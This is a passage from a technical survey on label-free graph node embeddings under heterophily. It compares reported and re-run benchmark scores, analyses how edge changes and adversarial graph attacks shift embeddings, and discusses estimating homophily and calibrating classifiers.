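Edge-free channels predate GCN-MLP. For *S3GCL*, Wan, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained an MLP to agree with low-pass and high-pass views of the graph. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, S3GCL scored within three points of PolyGCL on Actor and all three university graphs. This fits the observation that PolyGCL's filters can already let the raw features through.

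### Original scores and later re-runs

The gains that researchers reported for their own methods often shrank in later comparisons. The table shows the lead of PolyGCL and LOHA over DGI, in points, in each method's own paper and in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. The original papers used random splits with 60% of the nodes for training and the unfiltered Squirrel and Chameleon graphs, while Zhao and colleagues used the standard fixed splits and the filtered graphs.

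| Graph | PolyGCL, own paper | PolyGCL, later | LOHA, own paper | LOHA, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | +17.7 | −7.5 | – | −6.1 |
| Chameleon | +13.4 | −0.8 | +14.8 | +2.9 |
| Cornell | +11.8 | −1.5 | +18.3 | +8.7 |
| Texas | +6.5 | +13.6 | +11.9 | +11.2 |
| Wisconsin | +10.5 | +20.9 | +19.5 | +21.8 |
| Actor | +9.1 | +6.1 | +10.2 | +5.4 |
| Amazon-Ratings | +1.6 | – | +6.0 | −4.3 |

PolyGCL's lead on Squirrel and Chameleon, like GraphACL's, disappeared once the duplicate pages were removed. SP-GCL scored 26 points higher than DGI on the original Squirrel but half a point lower on the filtered version. These large gains therefore probably came from the duplicates and are not evidence about heterophily.

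On the university graphs, the scores themselves changed much more than the leads show. PolyGCL, for example, fell from 82.6% to 43.8% on Cornell, and a somewhat smaller training set can hardly explain such a large drop. The ranking also depends on the paper. GraphACL leads DGI by 13 to 14 points on all three graphs in Xiao and colleagues' table but trails it by 3 to 12 points in Zou and colleagues'. GraphACL's scores are similar in both tables, so the reversal comes from DGI's scores. SP-GCL also beats DGI on all three graphs in Xiao and colleagues' table but loses on all three in Li and colleagues'.

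The later comparison has weaknesses too. LOHA's score on Amazon-Ratings dropped from 48.8% to 38.5%. The graph has over 24,000 nodes, so chance cannot explain the difference. Li and colleagues left LOHA out of their own comparison because they found no public implementation, but Zhao and colleagues say they reproduced such baselines with the official code. If Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild LOHA, their version may be worse than the original.

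Zhao and colleagues also did not re-run everything. Their PolyGCL scores on Roman-Empire, Amazon-Ratings and Arxiv-year are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, and PolyGCL ran out of memory on Roman-Empire when they measured its training time. PolyGCL's nine-point lead over DGI on Roman-Empire therefore comes from scores in two different set-ups. In Chen and colleagues' own run, DGI reached 58.6% on that dataset, 14 points behind PolyGCL.

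Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method, even on a large graph. On Roman-Empire, BGRL scored 39.3% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 68.7% in Xiao and colleagues', and CCA-SSG scored 42.8% and 67.4%. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same embedding size, while Xiao and colleagues tuned each method on validation data, which may explain part of the difference. DGI varied less, between 58.6% and 63.7%. It trailed PolyGCL in one paper and GraphACL in the other, both times by more than that 5.1-point gap.

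## How embeddings move when the graph is changed

The comparisons so far kept the graph fixed. In practice, people add and remove links, databases miss some edges and record others wrongly, and an attacker may plant false ones. An encoder that averages over neighbours passes these changes on to its embeddings. How much harm they do depends on heterophily and on the kind of change.

### Displacement, predictions and accuracy

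Embedding displacement is the distance $\lVert h_i' - h_i\rVert$ between a node's vectors before and after a change to the graph. Displacement, a change in the class that a linear probe predicts for the node, and a change in average test accuracy are distinct, and any of them can be large while another is small.

For a linear probe, the link between displacement and prediction is exact. The probe prefers class $k$ to class $m$ if $(w_k - w_m)\cdot h_i + b_k - b_m$ is positive, and a displacement changes this quantity by

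$$(w_k - w_m)\cdot(h_i' - h_i).$$

Only the part of an embedding's movement that points across the boundary between classes can change the node's predicted class. For example, if embeddings have two coordinates and the boundary is where the first is zero, a node at (0.1, 5) changes class if it moves 0.2 to the left, but not if it moves 10 upwards. A node keeps its class if it moves less than its distance from the nearest boundary.

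Average accuracy can hide changed predictions. If 50 of Cora's 1,000 test papers go from right to wrong and 50 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 100 predictions have changed. An attack aimed at ten papers can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if it succeeds on all ten. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about targeted attacks in general.

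The distance an embedding moves is least informative when the encoder has been retrained. Reordering DGI's 512 coordinates leaves its loss unchanged if the discriminator's matrix $W$ changes to match, so two training runs can produce the same embeddings with their coordinates in a different order. Swapping two coordinates could move an embedding from (3, 0) to (0, 3), a distance of 4.2, but a probe trained on the new embeddings would work just as well. Researchers therefore often rotate one set of embeddings onto the other before measuring distances, or check whether each node keeps the same nearest neighbours.

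Low displacement alone does not make an embedding good, since an encoder with a constant output has a displacement of zero. In *Representation Integrity in Temporal Graph Learning Methods*, Kooshafar (2025) compares 42 candidate measures of whether embeddings move in proportion to changes in a graph that evolves over time. The only one that passed every test was the correlation between the size of the change in the graph and the size of the change in the embeddings. Models that scored well on it also tended to predict the next edges better.

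### Random and adversarial changes, before and after training

A model can withstand thousands of random edge changes, like those caused by recording errors, and still fail when an adversary changes a handful of edges chosen to do the most damage. Testing a model with random noise therefore reveals little about how it would perform under attack.

The effect also depends on when the graph is changed. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the encoder and probe have been trained on the clean one. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph first, and the model trains on the damaged version. Because DGI's encoder and probe are trained separately, there is also a case in between, in which a user keeps the old encoder but fits a new probe to the changed embeddings. A new probe corrects for any shift that moves whole classes together, such as a change of sign.

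Zhang and colleagues study only poisoning, because they consider evasion hard to carry out against node embeddings when the encoder usually sees every node during training. But anyone who trains an encoder once and recomputes the embeddings as the graph grows is exposed to evasion. *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* (In, Yoon and Park, 2023) points out that label-free methods draw their training signal from the graph itself, so poisoning the graph also damages that signal.

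### What one edge does

Take an encoder that gives node $i$ the plain average $\bar x_i$ of its own features and those of its $d$ neighbours. The sum of these $d+1$ vectors is $(d+1)\,\bar x_i$. If a new neighbour $k$ arrives, the average becomes

$$\bar x_i' = \frac{(d+1)\,\bar x_i + x_k}{d+2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar x_i' - \bar x_i = \frac{x_k - \bar x_i}{d+2}.$$

Adding an edge to a node with $d$ neighbours moves the node towards its new neighbour by a fraction $1/(d+2)$ of the distance between them. Removing a neighbour $j$ moves the node by $(\bar x_i - x_j)/d$, away from $j$. If the node has four neighbours, adding an edge moves it a sixth of the distance and removing one moves it a quarter. Nodes with few neighbours move furthest in both cases.

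How much harm this does depends on the node's initial margin, which is the distance of its class signal from the boundary at zero. In the two-class block model with $m = 1$ and four neighbours, the average class signal is 0.84 at $h = 0.9$ and −0.44 at $h = 0.1$. The harmful new neighbour belongs to the other class under homophily and to the node's own class under heterophily, because there the probe has learned to recognise a node by its unlike neighbours.

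| | $h = 0.9$ | $h = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Margin after one harmful edge | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Displacement | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Share of the margin lost | 37% | 55% |
| Harmful edges needed to reverse the margin | 5 | 3 |

The heterophilic node moves less but loses a larger share of its margin, because its margin is smaller to begin with. With twenty neighbours the two cases are close, at 18 and 16 harmful edges.

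Deleting edges at random produces a larger contrast. Suppose every node loses two of its four neighbours at random and the probe stays the same. At $h = 0.9$ the average margin hardly changes, from 0.84 to 0.87, and accuracy falls from 95% to 91% because fewer neighbours cancel less noise. At $h = 0.1$ the margin drops from 0.44 to 0.20 and accuracy from 81% to 63%, while the features alone would give 84%. At least in this model, when nodes have few neighbours, missing edges reduce accuracy far more on a heterophilic graph than on a homophilic one.

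A real GCN layer weights neighbours by degree, so a new neighbour has more influence if it has few other connections. If a node with four neighbours gains one that had no other connections, the new neighbour gets a weight of 0.29. If the new neighbour has twenty other neighbours, its weight is only 0.09. The new edge also changes the degrees of the two nodes it joins, so the embeddings of their existing neighbours shift slightly as well.

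In and colleagues derive the displacement for a one-layer GCN without a nonlinearity and find that it is large under the same two conditions: the node has few neighbours, and the new neighbour's features differ from those the node already averages. They also trained GRACE on CiteSeer and on a co-author graph and looked for the edges that would raise its loss most. Those edges mainly joined poorly connected nodes with dissimilar features. Both graphs are homophilic, and GRACE's loss does not use labels, so the finding concerns displacement more than classification. In the block model at $h = 0.1$, a new neighbour from the other class raises the margin from 0.44 to 0.53.

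### Expected displacement

Most theory of stability asks how far embeddings could move for the worst possible features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, ask how far they move on average over the features that the data are likely to contain. Let $E$ be the difference between the averaging matrix of the original graph and that of the changed one. A feature $x$, with one value per node, then produces the embedding change $Ex$. If $K = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ records how strongly the values at each pair of nodes go together, the expected squared displacement, summed over nodes, is

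$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E x\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\left(E K E^\top\right).$$

This result is exact and follows from writing the squared length as a trace and taking the expectation inside. It needs no assumption about the feature distribution beyond $K$.

The same new edge can have different effects for different $K$. Consider again a node with four neighbours, plain averaging over the node and its neighbours, and features with a mean square of 1 at every node. If all six values, including the new neighbour's, are unrelated, the node's expected squared displacement is $1.2/36$, about 0.03. If the new neighbour always has the same value as the node and its existing neighbours, the displacement is zero. If the node and its existing neighbours always agree and the new neighbour always has the opposite value, the expected squared displacement is $4/36$, about 0.11. Edges between nodes that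 usually differ move embeddings most, which is why a homophilic graph is sensitive to edges between classes.

The formula contains no labels, so it does not distinguish harmful movement from harmless movement. In the table above, the edge with the smaller displacement was more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found, however, that choosing edges to maximise expected displacement lowered accuracy in node and graph classification more than existing methods did. Expected displacement is therefore a reasonable guide to which edges matter, but it gives no guarantee for any particular node.

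The bound on how often a feature exceeds the average is also loose, because it holds for any quantity that cannot be negative. The chance that a squared displacement is more than twice its expected value is at most 50%, and the chance that it is more than ten times its expected value is at most 10%.

For a network with $L$ layers and $f$ features, the exact formula gives way to an upper limit, a constant times

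$$(L-1)\,\lVert E\rVert^2\operatorname{tr}(K) + \operatorname{tr}\left(EKE^\top\right),$$

where $\lVert E\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector and the constant grows with $f$ and with the size of the learned weights. The first term uses only the total strength of the features and ignores how they relate to the edges. It is never smaller than the second term once there are two layers, so much of the advantage over a worst-case analysis disappears. DGI's encoder for the citation graphs has one layer and avoids this problem.

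For one-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that if one expected change is larger than another before an activation function such as ReLU, it is always at least as large after it. This cannot be true in general. ReLU turns both −3 and −1 into zero, so it removes a change of 2, but it keeps the smaller change from 1 to 2.

The analysis keeps the trained weights fixed, so it describes evasion and does not cover poisoning.

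### Attacks and homophily

In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove for a simplified case that an attack on a homophilic graph has to make it less homophilic. Their model is two rounds of plain averaging followed by a linear classifier trained with labels. Each node's features are its class plus a uniform background. A share $h$ of its neighbours are in its class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The attacker changes a single edge of a target node after training. If the graph is homophilic, the target's loss rises only if the attacker adds an edge to a node of another class or removes one to a node of the same class. Changing the target's own edges also does more damage than changing edges further away.

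The converse does not hold, as Zhu and colleagues note. Many changes that lower homophily do no harm, for example to well-connected nodes.

On heterophilic graphs, whether a harmful edge joins nodes of the same class or different classes depends on how many neighbours the two nodes have. For example, a node in a graph with five classes may have no same-class neighbours. If it has three neighbours, its own class makes up a quarter of the average, which includes the node itself, and each other class averages 19%. The classifier can recognise the node's class by its larger share. Adding a same-class neighbour strengthens this pattern, so a harmful edge must again lead to a different class. With twenty neighbours, the node's own class makes up only 5% and each other class averages 24%. The classifier now recognises the class by its small share, and adding a same-class neighbour weakens the pattern.

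Zhu and colleagues' theorem makes this precise. With $C$ classes, a target that has at most $C-2$ neighbours loses only through changes that increase heterophily, whatever the value of $h$. For better-connected targets the direction reverses if the other node also has enough neighbours, at least

$$d_a = \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2},$$

and if $h$ lies below a limit that is itself below $1/C$. With five classes and twenty neighbours at both ends, that limit is 0.12. With ten neighbours at both ends it is 0.04, so the reversal needs a graph almost without same-class edges.

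Pages in Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin have about three neighbours each and five classes, so most of them are in the group harmed only by changes that increase heterophily. Roman-Empire has eighteen classes, so every word with at most sixteen neighbours is also in that group. The two-class block model behaves differently because every connected node counts as well connected when $C = 2$. If the nodes at both ends of an edge have four neighbours, the theorem's limit is 0.25, and at $h = 0.1$ the harmful edge connects a node to its own class, as in the earlier table.

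The theorem does not cover more regular heterophilic graphs, because it assumes that a node's neighbours from other classes are spread evenly over those classes. Suppose that nodes of class A link only to class B, and nodes of class C only to class D. An attacker who replaces an A node's link to a B node with a link to a D node makes the A node look like a member of C, but homophily is zero before and after. So a drop in homophily is not a reliable sign of an attack on such a graph.

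### Keeping a node's own features apart

Changing an edge never changes a node's own features, so an encoder that keeps them separate from the neighbourhood average has one part that edge changes cannot affect. In a simplified setting, Zhu and colleagues compare plain averaging with a layer that gives the node's own vector a fixed weight $\alpha$ and the neighbourhood average a weight of $1-\alpha$. They prove that a harmful edge raises the loss by less with the second layer if $\alpha$ is larger than the weight the node would get in the plain average. The proof covers only graphs with $h > 1/C$.

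The block model gives a rough estimate of the effect. With four neighbours and $h = 0.9$, the neighbourhood average without the node itself has a class signal of 0.8, and one harmful edge lowers it to 0.44. Weighting this average equally with the node's own signal of 1 gives a margin of 0.90 before the attack and 0.72 after, a loss of 20%, compared with 37% for plain averaging. At $h = 0.1$ the neighbourhood average changes sign, so subtracting it gives the same margins, and the loss is again 20%, compared with 55% for plain averaging. Equal weighting cancels less noise, however, so without an attack its accuracy at $h = 0.9$ is 94%, compared with 95% for plain averaging.

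Networks trained with labels can learn to subtract. A label-free method can at least keep both parts and leave the choice to the probe.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on supervised networks, several of which, such as GraphSAGE, H2GCN and FAGCN, already separate the two parts. Under attack, the networks with this design beat those without it by up to 40.0% on homophilic graphs and 48.9% on heterophilic ones, though the typical gain was smaller. The two groups did about equally well on unattacked graphs.

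The MLP part of GCN-MLP ignores the edges, so if a change to the edges after training moves the GCN part, the final embedding moves only half as far at the usual equal weighting. The encoder DGI uses for citation graphs has no MLP part.

### Variation between training runs

Retraining the encoder on an unchanged graph also moves the embeddings, because DGI's starting weights and shuffles are random. A claim that poisoning displaces retrained embeddings therefore needs evidence that they move further than a new random seed would move them.

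Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, measured the baseline variation in embeddings between training runs, with the graph and settings fixed. They tested five methods, including DGI, on seven real graphs with embedding sizes from 4 to 4,096, and trained 30 times for each combination. They compared the embeddings and, separately, the predictions that classifiers made from them.

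Embedding size had a large effect on stability, but the direction depended on the method. Larger node2vec embeddings were more stable, while larger embeddings from GraphSAGE and VERSE, a method that learns vectors to match a chosen measure of similarity between nodes, were often less stable. The most stable size was not always the most accurate. No single noise floor applies to every case, so a test of DGI with 512 dimensions needs repeated runs of DGI at that size on the same graph. The researchers tuned each method at 128 dimensions and reused those settings for other sizes, which is a limitation of the study.

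Schumacher and colleagues also cite earlier findings that average accuracy varies little between runs while individual predictions differ substantially. Two probes that are each right on 82% of the nodes could agree on every node, but they would disagree on 36% if they made mistakes on entirely different nodes.

Because the encoder stays frozen in an evasion test, none of the embeddings' movement comes from a change of seed. The damage still differs between trained encoders, so these tests also need several runs.

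### Random changes cost little on homophilic graphs

Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested DGI in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*. They trained the encoder without labels, trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, froze both, and then changed 5% of the edges. They repeated this with 15 random starts on four citation graphs and ran a GCN trained with labels for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the attack, it shows the more damaging of two methods with access to the trained model.

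| Graph | DGI, clean | DGI, random changes | DGI, attacked | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.2 | 82.7 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 59.4 |
| CiteSeer | 72.9 | 72.6 | 67.5 | 64.0 | 47.7 |
| PubMed | 81.5 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 57.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 60.2 | 59.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 49.6 |

Random changes to the graph lowered DGI's score by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 2.0 points, so on the three smaller graphs the drop is smaller than the typical variation between seeds.

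The result is much the same for graph networks when the random changes are larger. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GRL-Safety, a benchmark that covers twelve methods and 25 datasets. One of its tests deletes each edge with probability 0.5 and averages the loss of accuracy over CiteSeer, DBLP, PubMed and WikiCS.

| Method | Points lost |
|---|---|
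| node2vec | 9.8 |
| DeepWalk | 9.6 |
| OFA, a model pretrained on many graphs | 5.9 |
| GAT, trained with labels | 1.5 |
| UniGraph2, a model pretrained on many graphs | 1.4 |

The random-walk methods use only the edges, so deleting half the edges removes half their data. GAT also uses the node features, here vectors from a language model, which the deletion leaves intact. The methods are not compared under quite the same conditions, because DeepWalk has no encoder to apply to a changed graph and has to learn its vectors again.

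When Guo and colleagues added strong random noise to the features instead, OFA lost 12.0 points and UniGraph2 5.2, while GAT lost 1.3. How well a method tolerated missing edges did not predict how well it tolerated noisy features.

GRL-Safety does not test DGI, but it does test two other label-free methods, BGRL and the masked-reconstruction method GraphMAE, which averaged 71.7% and 72.8% after the deletion. Its four graphs also provide no evidence about heterophily. CiteSeer, PubMed and the usual version of DBLP are homophilic, and researchers generally treat WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science, as homophilic too. The block model predicts only a small loss on homophilic graphs, and its prediction of an 18-point loss at $h = 0.1$ is untested here.

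### Attacks on DGI

In Guerranti and colleagues' test, an attack that chose which edges to change lowered DGI's accuracy on Cora by 7.5 points, more than ten times the loss from randomly changing the same number of edges. If each edge counts once, the attack changed about 264 edges, or 5% of Cora's total. The loss amounts to roughly 75 of the 1,000 test papers, or about one fewer correct prediction for every three or four changed edges.

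DGI still lost much less than the GCN, which lost 16 to 19 points on the same graphs. Guerranti and colleagues suggest that this is because DGI's training teaches the encoder to distinguish a corrupted graph from the real one. The encoder's design alone cannot be the reason, because GraphCL, which trains on altered copies of the graph, used the same one-layer encoder with 512 outputs on Cora and lost 17 points.

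DGI's lead is uncertain for two reasons. The first is that the GCN figures come from untuned settings and may be unreliable. Its 77.6% on Cora is well below the 81.5% that Veličković and colleagues list, and on ogbn-arxiv it falls from 52.4% to 9.1% in the study's summary but from 68.2% to 49.6% in the detailed results. The second reason is that an attack shows only that a model is at least this weak. If the search for harmful edges worked poorly against DGI's embeddings, DGI would look robust without being so.

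In and colleagues tested DGI-ADV, a version of DGI that trains partly on attacked graphs to become more robust. They compared it on Cora with GRACE and with a version of GRACE that replaces the GCN with an MLP and so ignores the edges.

| Method and timing of the attack | Clean | 5% of edges | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGI-ADV, before training | 83.7 | 79.4 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 48.1 |
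| DGI-ADV, after training | 83.7 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 62.9 | 49.2 |
| GRACE, before training | 82.1 | 78.4 | 75.5 | 66.1 | 51.3 |
| GRACE, after training | 82.1 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 67.6 | 51.5 |
| GRACE with an MLP | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Poisoning and evasion did nearly the same damage, differing by at most 1.5 points. Training on the damaged graph therefore seems to matter little compared with averaging over its edges. This fits the finding that DGI reaches much of its accuracy on citation graphs before any training. At an attack size of 15%, DGI-ADV is no better than the model that ignores the edges, and at 25% it is 15 points worse. Its adversarial training gave it no advantage over GRACE beyond the smallest attack.

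Training on attacked graphs reduces the influence of a node's own features on its embedding. This matters particularly on heterophilic graphs, where those features are often the best information available. In and colleagues counted how many of each node's ten nearest neighbours by features were still among its ten nearest by embedding. Adversarially trained GRACE kept fewer of them than ordinary GRACE at every strength of attack, although it classified better. Attacks tend to join nodes with dissimilar features, and adversarial training trains the encoder to give a node the same embedding with and without such neighbours, which makes the node's own features count for less.

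Their own method keeps that information by adding a second graph that joins each node to those with the most similar features, so the attacker controls none of its edges. The method scored 79.0% on Cora after a 10% poisoning attack, 5.7 points above DGI-ADV.

Two other papers attack DGI on the same kind of graph. *Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses Cora and CiteSeer. Its method is called GraphACL but is unrelated to the GraphACL of Xiao and colleagues. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, show that DGI's embedding clusters on Cora are harder to tell apart after an attack.

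There seems to be no published test of ordinary DGI under attack on a heterophilic graph.

### The same attack on different tasks

The damage an attack does depends on what the embeddings are used for. Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned graphs before training GCA, a method related to GRACE that protects important edges when it alters the graph. Some of the attacks used labels, while others, including their own, did not. They then tested the embeddings on node classification and on distinguishing hidden edges from unconnected pairs of nodes.

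On CiteSeer, with 10% of the edges changed, an attack that used the labels cut classification accuracy to 29.5%, while a label-free attack cut it to 53.7%. The scores for finding hidden edges were almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.861, where 0.5 is chance. The stronger attack removed most of the embeddings' value for predicting a paper's topic but left them about as good as the others at recognising a citation. A user who checked only one of the two tasks would have misjudged the other.

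An attack designed for random-walk embeddings hardly hurt GCA, which still scored 76.7% on Cora after 10% of the edges were changed. The same attack looks harmless or serious depending on the embedding method it is used against, so a good score against an attack designed for a different kind of method is no evidence of robustness.

Individual nodes also differ in how much a changed edge affects them. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-tested seven attacks on supervised networks in more than 453,000 experiments. Attackers could change one edge per target. On Cora, the attacks that search for a harmful edge made a GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of targets when the edge was changed after training, and 29% to 33% when the GCN was trained on the changed graph. A simple baseline that picks edges using only degrees and features caused 13% and 15% of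 targets to be misclassified in the same two settings.

These shares don't represent the whole graph, because the 50 targets included the ten least secure correct predictions. They also included the ten best-connected nodes, which earlier studies often left out. Ngo and colleagues found well-connected nodes harder to attack, as the factor $1/(d+2)$ suggests, and argue that leaving them out made attacks look stronger than they are.

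### Attacks on a heterophilic graph

Zhao and colleagues provide a test of label-free methods on a heterophilic graph, though without DGI. The attacker knew the trained model and had a budget of 15%, which limits how much of the graph the attack may change. On Wisconsin, the results were:

| Method | Clean | Attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphACL | 69.2 | 8.0 | 61.2 |
| PolyGCL | 76.1 | 66.3 | 9.8 |
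| GCN-MLP | 85.1 | 81.0 | 4.1 |

Zhao and colleagues' test set has about 50 pages, so the drop in accuracy amounts to two pages for GCN-MLP and five for PolyGCL, which makes those two hard to tell apart. GraphACL's drop of about 30 pages is too large to be noise, and its final accuracy is well below the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. The attack must have moved most pages across a class boundary, which the block model also predicts when there are more harmful edges than a small margin can absorb.

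The ranking is what one would expect from separating a node's own features, since GraphACL relies on a GCN, while GCN-MLP and PolyGCL can use the raw features directly.

However, robustness is easy to achieve on Wisconsin, because a method can ignore the edges there and lose little performance. Roman-Empire would be a harder test, because an encoder needs the edges there and is therefore vulnerable to changes in them.

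It is hard to guess how much DGI would lose on Wisconsin. DGI uses the same kind of GCN encoder as GraphACL and has no separate channel for a node's own features, which suggests a large loss. Each changed edge also matters more on Wisconsin, because pages there have few neighbours. On the citation graphs, though, DGI lost less than half as much as GraphCL with the same encoder.

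## What users of the embeddings can rely on

People who receive node embeddings from another team often know little about them beyond an average benchmark score. To build on the embeddings safely, they need them to be useful both on average and for the particular nodes their application is about. The embeddings should also change little when the graph changes a little, and a classifier that uses them should be less confident about the nodes it often gets wrong.

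### Usefulness on average

DGI trails the best label-free methods by about 3 to 30 points on heterophilic graphs. Users without labels will probably get worse results than the published ones, because researchers use labels to tune label-free methods. Xiao and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on labelled validation nodes, and their list of settings for GraphACL allows 7,560 combinations. Zhao and colleagues did the same, with validation sets that contain 32% of the nodes on six of their heterophilic graphs.

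A user without labels can only compare pretext losses, and a low loss does not show that the embeddings separate the classes. In the faulty DGI run on ogbn-arxiv described earlier, the loss fell below 0.001 while the embeddings became worse than those of an untrained encoder.

Some users skip the classifier and cluster the embeddings. Xiao and colleagues did this with k-means and scored the clusters by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the classes and 100 if they match exactly. DGI scored 43.9 on CiteSeer, 34.2 on Texas, 24.4 on Arxiv-year and 15.9 on Cornell, compared with 46.8, 43.3, 29.8 and 22.8 for GraphACL, the best method. Clusters from any of these methods are therefore a poor guide to the classes on Cornell.

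### Nodes whose neighbours differ from them

A homophilic graph also contains nodes with mostly unlike neighbours. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports both kinds of neighbourhood in every graph it examined. An average score combines results for the two kinds, which can differ very widely. The table compares the scores given earlier for nodes whose neighbours all belong to other classes with the scores for all test nodes.

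| Graph | GraphACL, all nodes | GraphACL, only unlike neighbours | GCN-MLP, all nodes | GCN-MLP, only unlike neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.2 | 36.3 | 77.3 | 39.1 |
| CiteSeer | 73.6 | 31.1 | 70.1 | 33.0 |
| PubMed | 82.0 | 43.4 | 79.0 | 54.1 |

GraphACL loses 39 to 48 points on these nodes. On PubMed, which has three classes, it does only about ten points better than guessing. Such failures barely change the average accuracy if the group is small. If 5% of Cora's test nodes had only unlike neighbours and GraphACL misclassified all of them, its average would fall by 1.8 points.

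The encoder may not cause the whole gap, because a paper that cites only other fields may also use unusual words or have a doubtful label. GCN-MLP's edge-free channel helps these papers only a little on Cora and CiteSeer but much more on PubMed, so PubMed's features contain class information that GraphACL loses. The comparison does not include DGI, but DGI uses the same kind of encoder as GraphACL and probably has a similar gap.

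On a heterophilic graph, the nodes at risk of misclassification may be those with similar neighbours. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues from theory that accuracy falls the further a node's local homophily is from the whole graph's, and finds similar patterns in real graphs. In the two-class block model with many neighbours and strong heterophily, for example, the probe learns a reversed class signal, so it almost always misclassifies a node whose neighbours mostly share its class. The paper also warns that when nodes represent people, a graph neural network may treat them unequally because of their position in the graph.

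The embeddings are also less reliable for poorly connected nodes. In their GRL-Safety benchmark, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on the better-connected nodes and tested them on the least connected. Of the twelve methods, GraphMAE had the smallest average drop, 6.75 points over six datasets, and the random-walk methods had the largest. This test is harder than splitting an ordinary score by degree, because the classifier has not trained on poorly connected nodes.

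Averages hide instability too. Random edge changes hardly lower DGI's average accuracy on the citation graphs, but they may still change many predictions.

### Detecting heterophily with few or no labels

Wang and colleagues point out that homophily depends on labels, so users without labels cannot tell whether a method that relies on homophily suits their graph. Wang and colleagues' own method comes with a guarantee for a linear classifier, but the guarantee assumes that a node's class alone determines the mix of its neighbours' classes, and checking this also requires labels.

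The usual small training sets help surprisingly little. An edge counts towards an estimate of homophily only if both its ends have labels. Cora has 5,278 edges and 140 labelled training papers among 2,708. If those papers were a random sample, only about

$$5278 \times \left(\frac{140}{2708}\right)^2 \approx 14$$

edges would join two labelled papers. With 60 labels on PubMed, the expected number is 0.4.

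Drawing edges at random and labelling both ends is much better. A hundred edges need at most 200 labels and give edge homophily with a standard error of at most 0.05, which is easily enough to distinguish Cora (0.81) from Actor (0.22). A hundred edges are too few to show in detail which classes tend to connect, since five classes can form fifteen kinds of pair.

Methods that estimate such patterns from partial labels are more than a decade old. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Heterophily* (Gatterbauer, 2014) estimated how strongly each class attracts or repels every other class and used the result to classify the remaining nodes. Its method was more accurate than the earlier LinBP, even though it did not know these relationships in advance. *Powerful Graph Convolutioal Networks with Adaptive Propagation Mechanism for Homophily and Heterophily* (2021) estimates homophily for pairs of nodes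 by combining an MLP's predictions with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges. Ordinary label propagation assumes that neighbours share a class, but the method is trying to estimate whether they do, so it learns the weight of each edge.

Estimates of edge homophily from predicted labels are also biased. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of nodes in a graph with five classes, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the other classes. The estimate would then be 0.59 where the true value is 0.9, and 0.14 where it is 0.1. A GCN's errors are not independent, because neighbours share much of the same input. It tends to give neighbours the same label, which pushes the estimate up.

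*HomoGCL* (2023) uses pairwise similarity, without labels, to estimate how likely a neighbour is to be a true positive example. This works if similar nodes share a class. But in a dating network, two people may have the same age and hobbies and still belong to different classes. Similarity between GCN embeddings is even less informative, because the GCN has already made neighbours alike.

Even an exact value for edge homophily doesn't show whether the neighbourhoods are useful. Xiao and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the mix of neighbour classes is among nodes of the same class. Texas scores 0.79, Actor 0.68 and Cornell 0.40. Actor's fairly high score doesn't help a GCN, because nodes of different classes also have nearly the same mix of neighbours. A user therefore has to compare neighbourhoods between classes as well as within them.

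### Whether confidence falls where accuracy does

A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

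The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out labelled nodes. This changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

*Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (2021) found that graph networks trained with labels are usually underconfident, unlike most modern networks. *HoTS* (Tae, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared calibration methods on 18 graphs, training GCN and GAT on 20% of the nodes, calibrating on 10% and testing on the rest. Its own method gives each node a separate temperature, which depends on how concentrated the prediction is and on an estimate of the node's local homophily. The table shows calibration error in percent.

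| Graph | No correction | Temperature scaling | HoTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Roman-Empire | 12.3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Actor | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Squirrel | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
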